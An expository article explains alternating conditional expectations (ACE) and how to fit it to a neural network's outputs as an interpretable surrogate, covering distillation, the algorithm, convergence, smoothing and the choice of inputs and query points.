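# Alternating conditional expectations as an interpretable surrogate for deep networks

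## Surrogate models and conditional expectations

Alternating conditional expectations (ACE) is an algorithm for regression, which estimates an outcome from measured features. ACE finds one curve to transform the outcome and one to transform each feature, so that the transformed outcome is as close as possible to the sum of the transformed features. Breiman and Friedman described it in a 1982 Stanford technical report, *Estimating Optimal Transformations for Multiple Regression and Correlation*, and published a journal version under the same title in 1985.

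Statisticians usually fit ACE to data, but they can also fit it to the predictions of a deep neural network, a model that computes its output through several layers of simple units and may have millions of weights. The result is a small model that serves as a surrogate for the network and, unlike the network, can be read as a set of plots.

Most of the evidence on surrogates of this kind comes from models related to ACE. Researchers have trained other models with one curve per feature on the outputs of networks and measured their accuracy. No published study appears to have reported the accuracy of ACE trained this way. Theorems about ACE and good scores for related models are not measurements of an ACE surrogate's accuracy.

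### Training one model on the outputs of another

The *teacher* is the trained network whose outputs the analyst wants to reproduce. The *student*, or surrogate, is the simpler model that reproduces them. To train the student, the analyst runs a collection of inputs through the teacher and records the outputs. The analyst then trains the student in the usual way, using these outputs in place of any true outcomes. If the teacher estimates house prices, the student's training table lists the features of each house and the teacher's price estimate instead of the sale price.

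One reason to train a student is to save memory and time. Buciluǎ, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006), in *Model compression*, noted that the best models were often ensembles of hundreds or thousands of classifiers, too large and slow for a handheld device or a hearing aid. They compressed such ensembles into smaller, faster models. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, extended the idea, which they called *distillation*. In their speech-recognition experiment, a single network trained in the usual way classified 58.9% of audio frames correctly, and ten networks together classified 61.1%. A single network trained on the ten networks' combined outputs, along with the true labels, reached 60.8%.

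That student was also a neural network, no easier to interpret than its teacher, but the same reasoning applies to interpretable students. Hinton and colleagues argued that people tend to identify what a network has learned with its particular weights, and that it is better to think of this knowledge as a mapping from inputs to outputs. A model of a very different form can then compute the same mapping, or a close approximation.

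Readable student models are older than the name. In the mid-1990s Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, trained decision trees (flowcharts of yes-or-no questions) to classify cases as a given network did. They wanted such trees partly because designers and users need to understand how a system reaches its decisions before they can trust it. They also thought a network might have found a relationship in the data that nobody had noticed, which a readable version would let people examine.

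Networks often predict better than readable models trained directly on the data, and a readable model extracted from a network can do so too. On a set of heart-disease records, Craven and Shavlik found that the network classified 84.5% of test cases correctly, the tree extracted from it 81.8%, and a standard decision tree trained on the data 71.0%. Some of the extracted tree's gain may come from the extraction algorithm, which used richer tests at each branch and could query the network about as many extra cases as it needed. The richer tests alone don't seem to account for the gain, since a tree that used them but learned from the data got 74.6%.

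In a later example, an interpretable student model revealed unexpected behavior in a network. In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) trained a network on credit data in which sixteen features were each expected to move the prediction in a known direction. The student's curves matched the expected direction for fifteen of them. For the sixteenth, the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account, the curve rose where it should have fallen. The researchers then varied that feature in the network itself and found that the prediction rose for 70% of the cases.

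### Conditional expectation

ACE builds its curves out of a single operation. The *conditional expectation* of Y given X, written E[Y | X], is the average of Y over the cases that share a value of X. Here are six invented houses, with prices in thousands:

| Rooms | Near the centre | Far from the centre | Average given rooms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 220 | 180 | 200 |
| 6 | 230 | 190 | 210 |
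| 7 | 300 | 260 | 280 |
| Average given location | 250 | 210 | 230 |

The last column is the conditional expectation of price given rooms. E[price | rooms = 5] is 200, E[price | rooms = 6] is 210, and so on. This is a function that takes a number of rooms and returns an average price. The bottom row is the conditional expectation of price given location, and the corner is the overall average, 230.

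The average matters because it is the guess with the smallest squared error. Someone who knows only that a house has five rooms and guesses 200 is wrong by 20 in either case, for a total squared error of 400 + 400 = 800. A guess of 210 gives 100 + 900 = 1,000. *Generalized Additive Models* (Hastie and Tibshirani, 1986) states more generally that, under squared error, the best possible prediction from a set of features is the conditional expectation given those features.

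With a continuous feature such as floor area, hardly any two houses share a value, so there is nothing to average. Analysts then use a *smoother*, which estimates the conditional expectation at a point from nearby cases, for instance by averaging them or fitting a short straight line to them. Smoothers work well for one feature at a time but poorly for a dozen together, because few houses resemble each other in all twelve respects and the estimate has to draw on dissimilar ones. Hastie and Tibshirani give this as the chief motivation for models that handle each feature separately.

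For a surrogate, Y is the teacher's output. A trained network normally returns the same output for the same input, so all the spread in its estimates within a row of the table comes from the features that the average leaves out. If Y were the actual sale price, some of the spread would be noise.

### Additive models and how to read them

An *additive model* predicts by adding up one contribution per feature:

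prediction = c + φ₁(x₁) + φ₂(x₂) + … + φₚ(xₚ)

The constant c is the overall average. Each φ is a *feature transformation*, a curve that turns the value of one feature into its contribution to the sum. By convention, each curve averages zero over the data. Linear regression is the special case in which all the curves are straight lines.

Such a model fits the six houses exactly. The constant is 230. The rooms curve is −30, −20 and +50 at five, six and seven rooms, and the location curve is +20 near the centre and −20 far from it. A seven-room house far from the centre comes to 230 + 50 − 20 = 260, as in the table. On the rooms curve, the sixth room adds 10 and the seventh adds 70, wherever the house is. This makes the model easy to read, but it also restricts what the model can fit. If a seventh room were worth more near the centre than far from it, no pair of curves could reproduce the table.

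In this example the curves are the row and column averages minus 230, because each combination of rooms and location occurs exactly once. Real data are rarely so balanced. If we remove the five-room house far from the centre and the seven-room house near it, the row averages become 220, 210 and 260. Six-room houses now look cheaper than five-room ones, even though the sixth room still adds 10 near the centre, the only location where both sizes remain. An additive fit has to correct each curve for the others, so the algorithms cycle through the features repeatedly, re-estimating one curve at a time.

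Breiman and Friedman tried ACE on real house prices from 506 census tracts around Boston, with 13 features for each tract. The curve for the average number of rooms was roughly flat up to six rooms and then climbed steeply. An earlier analysis of the same data had used the square of the number of rooms, a shape chosen by experiment, but the ACE curve suggested that a square was a poor description. ACE left 11% of the variance unexplained, against 20% for the earlier hand-picked transformations. These percentages are not strictly comparable as measures of how well each method predicts prices in dollars, because each refers to a different transformation of the price. Both also measure fit on the same tracts used to estimate the curves, not on new data.

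The vertical extent of a curve shows how much its feature matters to the fit. Breiman and Friedman gave the standard deviation of each curve, on a scale where the transformed price has a standard deviation of 1. Rooms came first at 0.41 and the share of lower-status residents second at 0.34, while bordering the Charles River scored about 0.03. Some curves were hard to interpret. The one for nitrogen oxides, the pollutant that the earlier study was about, rose at low concentrations and fell at higher ones, which taken literally would mean that buyers pay more for slightly polluted air. More likely, the curve also reflects other differences between neighbourhoods. A curve shows how the fitted prediction changes with a feature, which may differ from the effect of changing that feature in the world.

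Still, as Tan and colleagues point out, a curve holds much more information than the single importance score per feature that many explanation methods produce. An importance score for the Boston data could show that the number of rooms matters, but not that it matters only above six.

### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

*Accuracy* is how close a model's predictions are to the true outcomes. *Fidelity* is how close the student's predictions are to the teacher's. *Faithfulness* is whether the student's explanation correctly describes how the teacher behaves or computes. The last two terms are not always used this way. Tan and colleagues, for example, call a student faithful when its predictions match the teacher's, which is fidelity as defined here.

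Craven and Shavlik measured accuracy as the percentage of test cases that a tree classified correctly, and fidelity as the percentage on which the tree and the network agreed. For heart disease, the tree had 81.8% accuracy and 94.1% fidelity. For recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene starts, it had 87.6% accuracy and 85.7% fidelity, so it agreed with the true labels more often than with the network.

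A student that closely copies a poor teacher will also predict poorly. Tan and colleagues trained additive students on two networks that predicted loan-risk scores, a small one with eight hidden units and a larger one with two layers of 512. Their tree-based student matched the small network more closely than the large one, with a root-mean-square error of 1.15 against 1.74. But the large network's student predicted the true scores more accurately, with an error of 2.35 against 2.82 for the small network's student.

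Faithfulness can fail even when fidelity is perfect. Suppose a network prices houses by floor area alone, and in the available data floor area and the number of rooms always increase together. A student could then assign the whole effect to the rooms curve. Its predictions would match the network's for every house in the data, but its explanation would be wrong, and the two models would disagree on a house with many tiny rooms. Conversely, the curves may give the average effect of each feature correctly while the predictions miss effects that depend on combinations of features.

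How a network behaves is also different from how it computes. In the survey *Explainable Deep Learning*, Ras, Xie and colleagues (2020) describe distillation into a "white-box" model as a way to get a surrogate explanation of the network's input-output mapping, but warn that the white-box model gives no deep insight into the network's internal representation of the data. This is to be expected, since training on outputs uses no information about the hidden layers. A surrogate could correctly describe how a network's predictions depend on the number of rooms without showing how the network computes them.

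### How ACE differs from a generalized additive model

The best-known family of additive models is the *generalized additive model*, or GAM, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced shortly after ACE. The simplest GAM fits a sum of curves to the untransformed output. Other GAMs use a *link function*, a fixed transformation that connects the average outcome to the sum and that the analyst chooses before fitting. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the standard choice is log(p/(1 − p)), which maps the interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line, so any value of the sum corresponds to a valid probability.

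ACE has no such choice to make in advance. It estimates an *output transformation*, θ, from the same data as the feature curves.

| Model | Form | Treatment of the output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear regression | E[Y \| X] = c + sum of straight lines | Left as it is |
| Additive model | E[Y \| X] = c + sum of curves | Left as it is |
| GAM with a link g | g(E[Y \| X]) = c + sum of curves | Analyst chooses g beforehand |
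| ACE | E[θ(Y) \| X] = sum of curves | Algorithm estimates θ |

House prices again show why this might help. Suppose a house's price is its floor area times a rate per square metre that depends on location. No sum of an area curve and a location curve equals that product, but the logarithm of the price is the log of the area plus the log of the rate. An analyst who suspects this can fit a GAM with a logarithmic link. Given enough data, ACE should find a transformation close to the logarithm without the analyst specifying it. The drawback is that ACE's curves add up to a transformed price, which the analyst has to convert back into money.

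The table does not show that a link function acts on the average outcome, whereas θ acts on each outcome before averaging. With noisy data the two differ; for example, the log of an average is not the average of the logs. A deterministic network has no noise to average over, so the two forms coincide for a surrogate. The remaining differences are whether the analyst or the algorithm picks the transformation, and how errors are measured in the fit.

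The students that Tan and colleagues measured are GAMs, with no estimated transformation of the output. They are sums of curves fitted directly to the network's scores in regression tasks and, in classification tasks, to its *logits*, the raw scores that a classifier computes before turning them into probabilities.

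## How the ACE algorithm finds the transformations

ACE estimates the output transformation θ along with the feature curves, and the best choice of each depends on the other. The algorithm therefore holds θ fixed while it improves the curves, then holds the curves fixed while it improves θ, and repeats. Each improvement step computes a conditional expectation, hence the name.

### The objective

Breiman and Friedman scored a set of transformations by the share of the transformed output's variance that the sum of curves fails to explain:

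e² = E[(θ(Y) − Σφᵢ(Xᵢ))²] / Var[θ(Y)]

Dividing by the variance matters. Without it, an algorithm could set every function to zero and get a perfect score, or divide every function by ten and cut the squared error a hundredfold without fitting anything better. ACE keeps the variance of θ(Y) at exactly 1, so the task becomes to minimise

E[(θ(Y) − Σφᵢ(Xᵢ))²]

Every function must also average zero. Otherwise an analyst could add 5 to one curve and subtract 5 from another without changing any prediction, so the heights of the curves would be arbitrary. Reversing the sign of θ and of every feature curve still gives the same error, so the plots sometimes come out upside down.

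ACE puts no other restriction on the functions, so they need not follow a formula or be monotonic. For an unordered feature such as district, φ is a list with one score per district.

### The inner loop

Take θ as given for the moment. To update the curve for feature k, ACE subtracts the contributions of all the other features from θ(Y), then averages what is left over among the cases that share a value of Xₖ:

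φₖ(Xₖ) ← E[θ(Y) − Σᵢ≠ₖ φᵢ(Xᵢ) | Xₖ]

A conditional expectation minimises squared error, so no other function of Xₖ would give a lower error while the other curves stay fixed. All the curves start at zero. ACE updates them one at a time, cycling through the features until a full pass no longer reduces the error. Statisticians call this procedure *backfitting*.

The invented house prices show why one pass may not be enough. Suppose the data contain only four of the six houses. Two are near the centre, one with five rooms at 220 and one with six rooms at 230. The other two are far from the centre, one with six rooms at 190 and one with seven rooms at 260. The average price is 225. The table shows how the curves change from pass to pass. Each pass updates the curve for rooms before the curve for location and leaves the price untransformed.

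| Pass | 5 rooms | 6 rooms | 7 rooms | Near | Far | Mean squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −5 | −15 | +35 | +10 | −10 | 100 |
| 2 | −15 | −15 | +45 | +15 | −15 | 25 |
| 3 | −20 | −15 | +50 | +17.5 | −17.5 | 6.25 |
| Limit | −25 | −15 | +55 | +20 | −20 | 0 |

After the first pass, the rooms curve includes part of the location effect, because the only five-room house is near the centre and the only seven-room house is far from it. Each later pass halves the remaining discrepancy. The curves converge to the same differences as for the full set of six houses, where one pass is enough.

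The order in which ACE updates the features affects the intermediate curves. The two houses near the centre average 225, and so do the two far from it. If ACE updates location first, the location curve is flat after the first pass, so location seems not to matter. The second pass brings it to ±10, and each later pass gives the values that the table shows for the pass before. If the algorithm stops too early, different orderings can give different curves. If it runs to convergence with exact averages, the order makes no difference unless the features are so closely related that different sets of curves fit equally well.

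### The outer loop

Once the feature curves have settled, ACE holds them fixed and updates θ:

θ(Y) ← E[Σφᵢ(Xᵢ) | Y] / ‖E[Σφᵢ(Xᵢ) | Y]‖

The double bars stand for the standard deviation, so the division restores the variance of 1. The numerator is the average of the summed curves over all cases with the same output. If a teacher network predicts the same price for ten houses, the new θ at that price is the average of their ten sums, divided by the standard deviation.

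For the current curves, the best θ is the conditional expectation of their sum given Y, rescaled to variance 1. The variance of θ is fixed at 1 and the variance of the sum doesn't change, so the squared error falls only if the covariance between the two rises. Among functions of Y with variance 1, the rescaled conditional expectation has the highest covariance with the sum.

ACE then returns to the inner loop with the new θ. Initially, θ is the centred and scaled output, so the first run of the inner loop fits an ordinary additive model, and any improvement over that model comes from later rounds.

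Neither loop can raise the error, because each step replaces one function with the best choice given the others, and the old function was one of the choices. The error also can't fall below zero, so it has to level off. It could in principle level off at a poor solution, and ruling that out takes a separate proof.

### A worked example

Let x₁ and x₂ be two independent features, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂. The product term is an interaction, since x₁ adds 1 to the output when x₂ is 0 and 2 when x₂ is 1. The four equally likely cases have outputs 0, 1, 1 and 3, with mean 1.25 and variance 1.1875.

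In the first run of the inner loop, θ is a linear function of y. The average of y is 0.5 when x₁ = 0 and 2 when x₁ = 1, so the curve for x₁, measured from the overall mean, is −0.75 at x₁ = 0 and +0.75 at x₁ = 1. By symmetry, the curve for x₂ is the same. The additive predictions are −0.25, 1.25, 1.25 and 2.75, each wrong by 0.25. They explain 1.125 of the total variance of 1.1875, so R² ≈ 0.947, which is the highest value any additive model of y itself can reach.

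The table shows the same numbers on ACE's scale, where θ has variance 1, and then continues to the next round.

| x₁ | x₂ | y | First θ | First sum | Second θ | Second sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.147 | −1.376 | −1.414 | −1.414 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.229 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | −0.229 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.606 | 1.376 | 1.414 | 1.414 |

ACE updates θ by averaging the first sum over the cases that share the same output. The averages are −1.376 at y = 0, zero at y = 1 and 1.376 at y = 3. Rescaling them to a variance of 1 gives −1.414, 0 and 1.414. The inner loop then finds a curve for each feature with values −0.707 and +0.707, and the sum of the curves equals θ in all four cases. The unexplained share of the variance falls from 0.0526 after the first inner loop to 0.0007 after the update of θ, and to zero after the second inner loop.

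The update changed the spacing of the outputs. On the original scale, 1 is twice as far from 3 as it is from 0. On the new scale the two distances are equal, which is the spacing that a sum of two identical curves produces. To predict y, the analyst inverts θ, so a sum of 1.414 gives 3. One update is enough here because the two features play identical roles, but most problems take several.

### Maximal correlation

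Minimising the error turns out to be the same as maximising a correlation. Write the sum of the feature curves as r times S, where S has variance 1, and let ρ be the correlation between θ(Y) and S. Expanding the square gives

E[(θ(Y) − rS)²] = 1 − 2rρ + r²

For functions of a given shape, the best scale is r = ρ, which gives an error of 1 − ρ². The error is therefore smallest when the correlation is highest. Breiman and Friedman proved that the smallest error is exactly 1 − ρ*², where ρ* is the highest correlation that any θ and any sum of curves can reach. ACE left 11% of the variance unexplained in the Boston housing data, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94.

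With a single feature, ρ* is the *maximal correlation* of X and Y, which statisticians used as a measure of dependence long before ACE. Ordinary correlation measures only linear association. If X is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and Y = X², their correlation is 0 even though X determines Y. Their maximal correlation is 1, because squaring X gives Y exactly. Maximal correlation lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 only if the variables are independent.

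With several features, the requirement that the curves add up can lower ρ*. The output of a deterministic teacher is a function of its inputs, so an unrestricted function of all the features together would always reach a correlation of 1. When ACE's ρ* for such a teacher is below 1, the shortfall comes entirely from additivity. For example, if the output is 1 when two fair coins differ and 0 when they match, ρ* is zero, even though the coins determine the output.

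### Why the algorithm finds the best solution

A full outer round finds the sum of curves closest to the current θ, averages that sum given Y, and rescales the result. Apart from the rescaling, this is a linear operation on functions of Y. It shrinks certain functions, called *eigenfunctions*, without changing their shape. The factor by which each one shrinks is its *eigenvalue*.

The starting θ is a weighted sum of eigenfunctions. Each round multiplies every term by its eigenvalue, so after enough rounds the term with the largest eigenvalue dominates. This is the *power method*, a standard way to find the leading eigenvector of a matrix. Breiman and Friedman showed that the largest eigenvalue is ρ*² and that its eigenfunction is an optimal θ, so the algorithm converges to the best solution and not just to any fixed point.

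The proof assumes that the algorithm uses exact conditional expectations and that the starting θ has a nonzero component along the top eigenfunction. It also assumes that no exact additive relation links the output and the features. This last assumption excludes any perfect fit, including the worked example above, even though ACE succeeds there.

The speed of convergence depends on the gap between the two largest eigenvalues. If they are 0.8 and 0.4, the unwanted ingredient halves relative to the wanted one in each round, and ten rounds reduce it about a thousandfold. If they are 0.80 and 0.76, the same reduction takes about 135 rounds.

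A small gap also makes the curves unstable. *Some Observations on ACE Methodology* (Buja and Kass, 1985), a comment published with the journal version of the ACE paper, gives an example in which the top two eigenvalues change places. Points are spread evenly over a disk, with X as the horizontal position and Y as the vertical. X and Y are uncorrelated but dependent, since a point near the left or right edge must have a Y close to zero. The optimal transformations are parabolas, which reach a correlation of 1/3. Stretching the disk into a tilted ellipse makes X and Y correlated, and once that correlation passes 1/4, straight lines become optimal.

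Two ellipses on either side of 1/4 look almost the same, and their maximal correlations are almost the same, but their optimal curves have completely different shapes. In simulations with 391 points, Buja and Kass saw the switch between correlations of 0.28 and 0.34, a little later than the theory predicts, and occasionally got cubic curves near the crossover. They cautioned against taking the parabolas as a remarkable discovery about the data. (A parabola for θ is also awkward for prediction, because two different outputs then share one transformed value.)

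The disk also shows why the condition on the starting θ matters. ACE normally starts from Y itself, and on the disk the average of Y is zero at every X. With exact averages, the feature curve would be zero and the algorithm could not progress. In a sample, the estimated averages differ from zero by chance, which lets the algorithm start.

Buja and Kass described a second problem, which arises when the data fall into two clusters, one low on both X and Y and the other high on both. A step function of each variable then gives a correlation of 1, so ACE finds the steps and misses any pattern within the clusters. This could plausibly affect a surrogate for a classifier whose outputs are mostly near 0 or 1, if some feature separates the same two groups. Buja and Kass suggested computing several of the largest eigenvalues and their eigenfunctions. If only the largest eigenvalue is close to 1, the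 analyst has some reassurance that the curves are stable.

Buja (1990), in *Remarks on Functional Canonical Variates, Alternating Least Squares Methods and Ace*, counted ACE and its relatives among the most powerful tools for data analysis, but warned that analysts who don't know the methods' artifacts could misinterpret the results. The R package *acepack* includes both ACE and a later method, AVAS, which works better when the correlation is low, according to the package's description.

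The stopping rule matters for the same reason. By default, the R version of ACE stops when R² changes by less than 0.01 in three consecutive iterations, according to RDocumentation. If the eigenvalues are again 0.80 and 0.76, and θ starts as an equal mixture of the two eigenfunctions, R² rises by only about 0.001 per round. The program therefore stops after the third round, when more than 40% of the variance of θ still comes from the wrong eigenfunction. The squared correlation is then about 0.78, close to the maximum of 0.80. A surrogate fitted this way would have nearly the highest possible fidelity but the wrong curves. A much smaller threshold avoids the problem but requires more rounds.

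### Estimating the averages from data

For categorical features, ACE takes the mean over the sample cases in each category. For continuous features, it needs a smoother to estimate the averages. Because ACE calls the smoother repeatedly, Breiman and Friedman wanted one that was fast and could adapt to local changes in the curve. They used the *supersmoother*, which Friedman and Stuetzle (1982) described in *Smoothing of Scatterplots*.

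The simplest smoother is a moving average. To estimate the curve at a point, it averages the k nearest cases in order of X. Its *span*, or bandwidth, is the number of cases in the window, and choosing it involves a trade-off. If the true curve is f and the scatter around it has variance σ², then the expected squared error at a point x is

(f(x) − average of f over the window)² + σ²/k

A wide window averages out more of the scatter than a narrow one, but it also flattens the curve's peaks and dips. For a surrogate, all of this scatter comes from the other features.

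Moving averages are biased near the edges of the data. At the right-hand end of a rising curve, every neighbour lies to the left and is lower, so the estimate is too low. The supersmoother instead fits a straight line within each window, which removes most of this bias.

Friedman and Stuetzle chose the span by *cross-validation*. The smoother predicts each case from its neighbours, leaving out the case itself, and uses the span with the smallest prediction errors. If the case were included, a window of one would always look best, because it reproduces every point exactly. The supersmoother compares a few spans this way and chooses separately for each region, so it can use narrow windows where the curve bends sharply and wide ones where the scatter is large. When several spans do about equally well, it uses the widest.

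Friedman and Stuetzle tested the smoother on 200 simulated points from a curve that bends less towards the right, where the noise is also greater. The chosen span widened from left to right, as it should, and beyond x = 0.7 it reached the program's maximum of 70% of the data.

Cross-validation relies on the errors of neighbouring cases being independent. If those errors tend to fall in the same direction, each can be partly predicted from the others, and the method picks spans that are too narrow. Ripley's help page for the R version, *Friedman's SuperSmoother*, repeats advice from the original code to use a fixed span of 0.2 to 0.4 in that situation, or when there are fewer than 40 cases. Correlated errors could arise when a surrogate is trained on inputs made by applying many small changes to a few originals, because neighbouring cases would then be similar in their other features as well.

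### Overfitting and outliers

Smoothing is essential for θ in particular. For example, a teacher with two binary features might output 0, 1, 1.1 and 0.1 for the cases (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The output is high when the features differ and low when they match, which is close to the coin example where ACE can explain nothing. But all four outputs are different, so without smoothing θ can take whatever value the sum requires in each case. Setting θ(0) = −1.41, θ(0.1) = 1.41 and θ(1) = θ(1.1) = 0 produces a perfect additive fit.

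The same trick works on any sample in which no two outputs are equal, which is usually the case for a network with a continuous output. Each average is then taken over a single case, so it equals that case's own sum, and R² goes to 1. A smoother prevents this by giving nearby outputs, such as 0 and 0.1, similar values of θ.

Breiman and Friedman used simulated data with known optimal transformations to test how much overfitting remains after smoothing. They drew x uniformly between 0 and 2π and computed y = exp(sin x + ε/2), where ε is standard normal noise. The optimal θ is the logarithm and the optimal φ is the sine. Since the sine has variance 1/2 and the noise term has variance 1/4, the true R² is 2/3 and the true ρ* is 0.8165.

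They generated 100 data sets of 200 points each. They ran ACE on each data set and, for comparison, computed the correlation directly using the known transformations, the logarithm and sine.

| Estimate | Mean ρ* | Standard deviation | Mean R² | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value | 0.8165 | | 0.667 | |
| Known transformations | 0.814 | 0.022 | 0.664 | 0.031 |
| ACE | 0.808 | 0.031 | 0.654 | 0.050 |

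With 100 points per data set, ACE's estimate of ρ* was on average 0.005 below the one from the known transformations, perhaps because smoothing flattened the curves a little. Severe overfitting would have made the estimates too high. Estimating the logarithm and the sine from the data reduced accuracy very little here, though it made the estimates of ρ* somewhat more variable.

This result is encouraging, but the problem is easy because the model has only one feature. Each extra feature adds another curve for ACE to fit to the same cases, so with a dozen features and a few hundred cases, the fitted R² could be considerably too high. For a surrogate, the analyst can check this by running new inputs through the teacher and comparing its outputs with the surrogate's predictions.

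ACE is also sensitive to outliers. Because it minimises squared error, a case that is ten times as far off as another counts a hundred times as much, and the supersmoother has no built-in protection against such cases. Friedman and Stuetzle proposed screening the data first. Their rule estimates the centre and spread around each point with running medians, which a few extreme values can't move far, and flags any case whose deviation is at least 4.5 times the local spread. Buja and Kass considered building a robust smoother into ACE itself but thought it might well harm the algorithm's overall performance.

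Screening is a drawback for a surrogate because a teacher's extreme outputs are usually values the network really computes, rather than recording errors. A student fitted without them will probably reproduce them badly. ACE has a partial remedy in θ, which can compress extreme outputs, but the first round uses the untransformed output, so extreme values have their full influence at the start.

### Convergence and sample size

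Smoothing also undermines the argument that the error cannot rise. With categorical data, ACE takes exact group averages, so every step minimises the error. *Alternating Least Squares* points out that most smoothers do not minimise a loss function, or at least not the one that the rest of the algorithm uses.

Breiman and Friedman could prove convergence on finite data only for a narrow class of smoothers. The histogram, which averages within fixed bins, is the only common smoother in that class, and they considered it a poor choice for ACE. With other smoothers, θ could in theory oscillate forever. In more than 1,000 runs with three types of smoother, they saw ACE fail to converge only once, on a very contrived data set. As a safeguard, their Fortran program keeps a new feature curve only if it raises R², but the program makes no such check when it updates θ.

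Breiman and Friedman also proved that the estimates are consistent, meaning that they approach the right answer as the sample grows. The proof requires consistent smoothers whose output stays in bounds. For a slightly modified version of the local straight-line smoother, the number of cases in each window has to grow without limit while the window's share of the sample shrinks fast enough. The theorem covers a version of ACE that resets the feature curves to zero before each inner loop. The published program carries them over from the previous round because that is faster, so the theorem doesn't quite apply to it. A simpler version, which makes one pass through the features per update of θ, ran at least twice as fast, but they couldn't prove that it converges.

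None of this says how many cases are enough. Huang and Xu (2019), in *On the Sample Complexity of HGR Maximal Correlation Functions for Large Datasets*, addressed that question for a simpler setting with a single discrete X and a discrete Y. There, the whole problem fits in a matrix whose entries compare how often each pair of values occurs with how often it would occur if X and Y were independent:

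(P(x, y) − P(x)P(y)) / √(P(x)P(y))

The largest singular value of this matrix (the most the matrix can stretch a unit vector) is the maximal correlation, and ACE is the power method applied to this matrix. Probabilities estimated from a sample are slightly wrong, so the matrix and the functions computed from them are slightly wrong too.

Huang and Xu used a measure called the learning error. For a single pair of functions, it is the squared correlation lost by using the estimated function of X instead of the true one. For large samples of n cases, the probability that this loss exceeds a small amount ε falls roughly like exp(−nεE), where E is a constant that depends on the true distribution. Halving the tolerated loss therefore about doubles the number of cases required.

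The curves need more data than the correlation does. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values, Huang and Xu showed that the squared distance between the true and estimated functions is at most

2 / (σ₁² − σ₂²) × learning error

The squares of the singular values are the eigenvalues of ACE's outer round, so the gap that governs the speed of convergence also affects the bound on the squared distance. Suppose the learning error is 0.001 and the function has a squared length of 1. With eigenvalues of 0.8 and 0.4, the squared distance is at most 0.005. With 0.80 and 0.76, it is at most 0.05, ten times as large, so guaranteeing equally precise curves takes about ten times as many cases.

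These formulas don't carry over directly to a surrogate with many features, because Huang and Xu allowed any function of X, not just sums of curves, and used exact averages over discrete values instead of a smoother. An analyst with a trained network can at least measure how stable the curves are by fitting ACE to several independent sets of inputs and comparing the plots.

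## Training an ACE model on a network's outputs

The closest published procedure is Tan and colleagues' method for training GAMs on the outputs of networks. The six steps below replace the GAM with ACE and assume a teacher network with a single output, such as a price or the logit of a yes-or-no classifier.

### 1. Choose the input variables

The student's inputs should be quantities that a person can interpret one at a time, such as age or income. They can differ from the teacher's inputs. In an experiment on pneumonia records, Tan and colleagues trained a network on features that medical experts had divided into ranges, then trained the student on the original continuous measurements. The student's curves for blood oxygen and respiration rate still showed steps at the boundaries of the ranges. If the student lacks a feature that the teacher uses, however, the curves for correlated features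 include part of its effect, and the rest appears as scatter around the fit.

The analyst must also specify each input's variable type. *ACE and AVAS for Selecting Multiple Regression Transformations* (Spector, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), the documentation for *acepack*, lists options for categorical, circular, monotone and linear variables. For a circular variable such as the hour of the day, the smoother's window wraps around midnight. Categories need numeric codes and a flag marking the variable as categorical. Without the flag, the program treats the codes as quantities and smooths across an arbitrary order. The monotone option stops a curve from changing direction, which removes small wiggles but would also hide a real turn in the network's behaviour. Breiman and Friedman advised running ACE without this constraint on θ first, because a θ that changes direction can be informative,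 and the same advice makes sense for the feature curves.

Pixels make poor inputs for ACE. An edge in an image is a difference between neighbouring pixels. If two pixels are each black or white at random, predicting whether there is an edge between them is the same problem as the two-coin example, where ACE can explain nothing. Ba and Caruana (2013), in *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, reported a related difficulty with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. Networks without convolution (layers that apply the same small filter across the whole image) did poorly at any depth, so Ba and Caruana gave their shallow students one convolutional layer. Even the networks without convolution could combine pixels, which ACE cannot. ACE's curves would also be of little use to a reader, because each photograph has 3,072 input values and no single value means much.

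Tokens, the words or word fragments that language models take as input, have similar problems. If each position in the text is a feature, the fifth token may be a noun in one text and a comma in the next. Using word counts instead gives features with a stable meaning, but "good" contributes the same amount after "not" as after "very".

*Concept Embedding Analysis* (2022) notes that surrogates need interpretable symbolic inputs, such as colour or age. It adds that, for images, concept-detecting models attached to the network can supply these inputs through their outputs. *PCACE* (2021) applies ACE to a network's hidden units instead.

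### 2. Choose the query points

The query points are the inputs on which the analyst runs the teacher. The training inputs are the easiest to obtain and contain realistic combinations of features. But the teacher may have memorised some of its training cases, so its outputs on them can differ from its behaviour on other inputs. Ba and Caruana had no other data for their speech task, so they reused all 1.1 million training points. They reported that this made the students less accurate, and that distillation works best with a much larger set of fresh, unlabelled inputs. For CIFAR-10, they added a million unlabelled images to the 50,000 training images.

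Hinton and colleagues, by contrast, found that the original training set worked well. Their teacher, a handwritten-digit classifier, was strongly regularised, which limits memorisation and may explain the difference. They also recommended training the student partly on the true labels. That can make a student more accurate, but it is a poor choice for a surrogate because the true labels pull the student away from the teacher wherever the teacher is wrong.

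Fresh inputs need no labels, but they may still be scarce. An analyst can generate as many synthetic ones as needed by drawing each feature independently from a range, shuffling each column of a real data set separately, or making small changes to real cases. The first two methods remove the correlations between features. If floor area and the number of rooms no longer increase together, the analyst can use ACE to find out which of them the network uses. But many of the resulting houses could not exist, such as one with nine rooms and 30 square metres, and training did little to determine the network's output for them. The curves then partly describe the network's behaviour on impossible houses, and they can change when the query distribution changes.

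The distribution of a single feature can affect the result. *Nonparametric modeling and spatiotemporal dynamical systems* reports that if one term in a two-variable model is normally distributed and the other uniformly, ACE can bend the ends of the normal term's curve.

The query points also need to cover the full range of outputs. Hinton and colleagues trained a student network to recognise digits without showing it any 3s. The student made 206 errors on the test set, 133 of them on the 1,010 threes. Most of these errors occurred because one constant, the student's bias for class 3, was too low. After the researchers raised it, the student classified 98.6% of the threes correctly. It could recognise them because the teacher's outputs for other digits include a small probability of 3, which carries information about what a 3 looks like.

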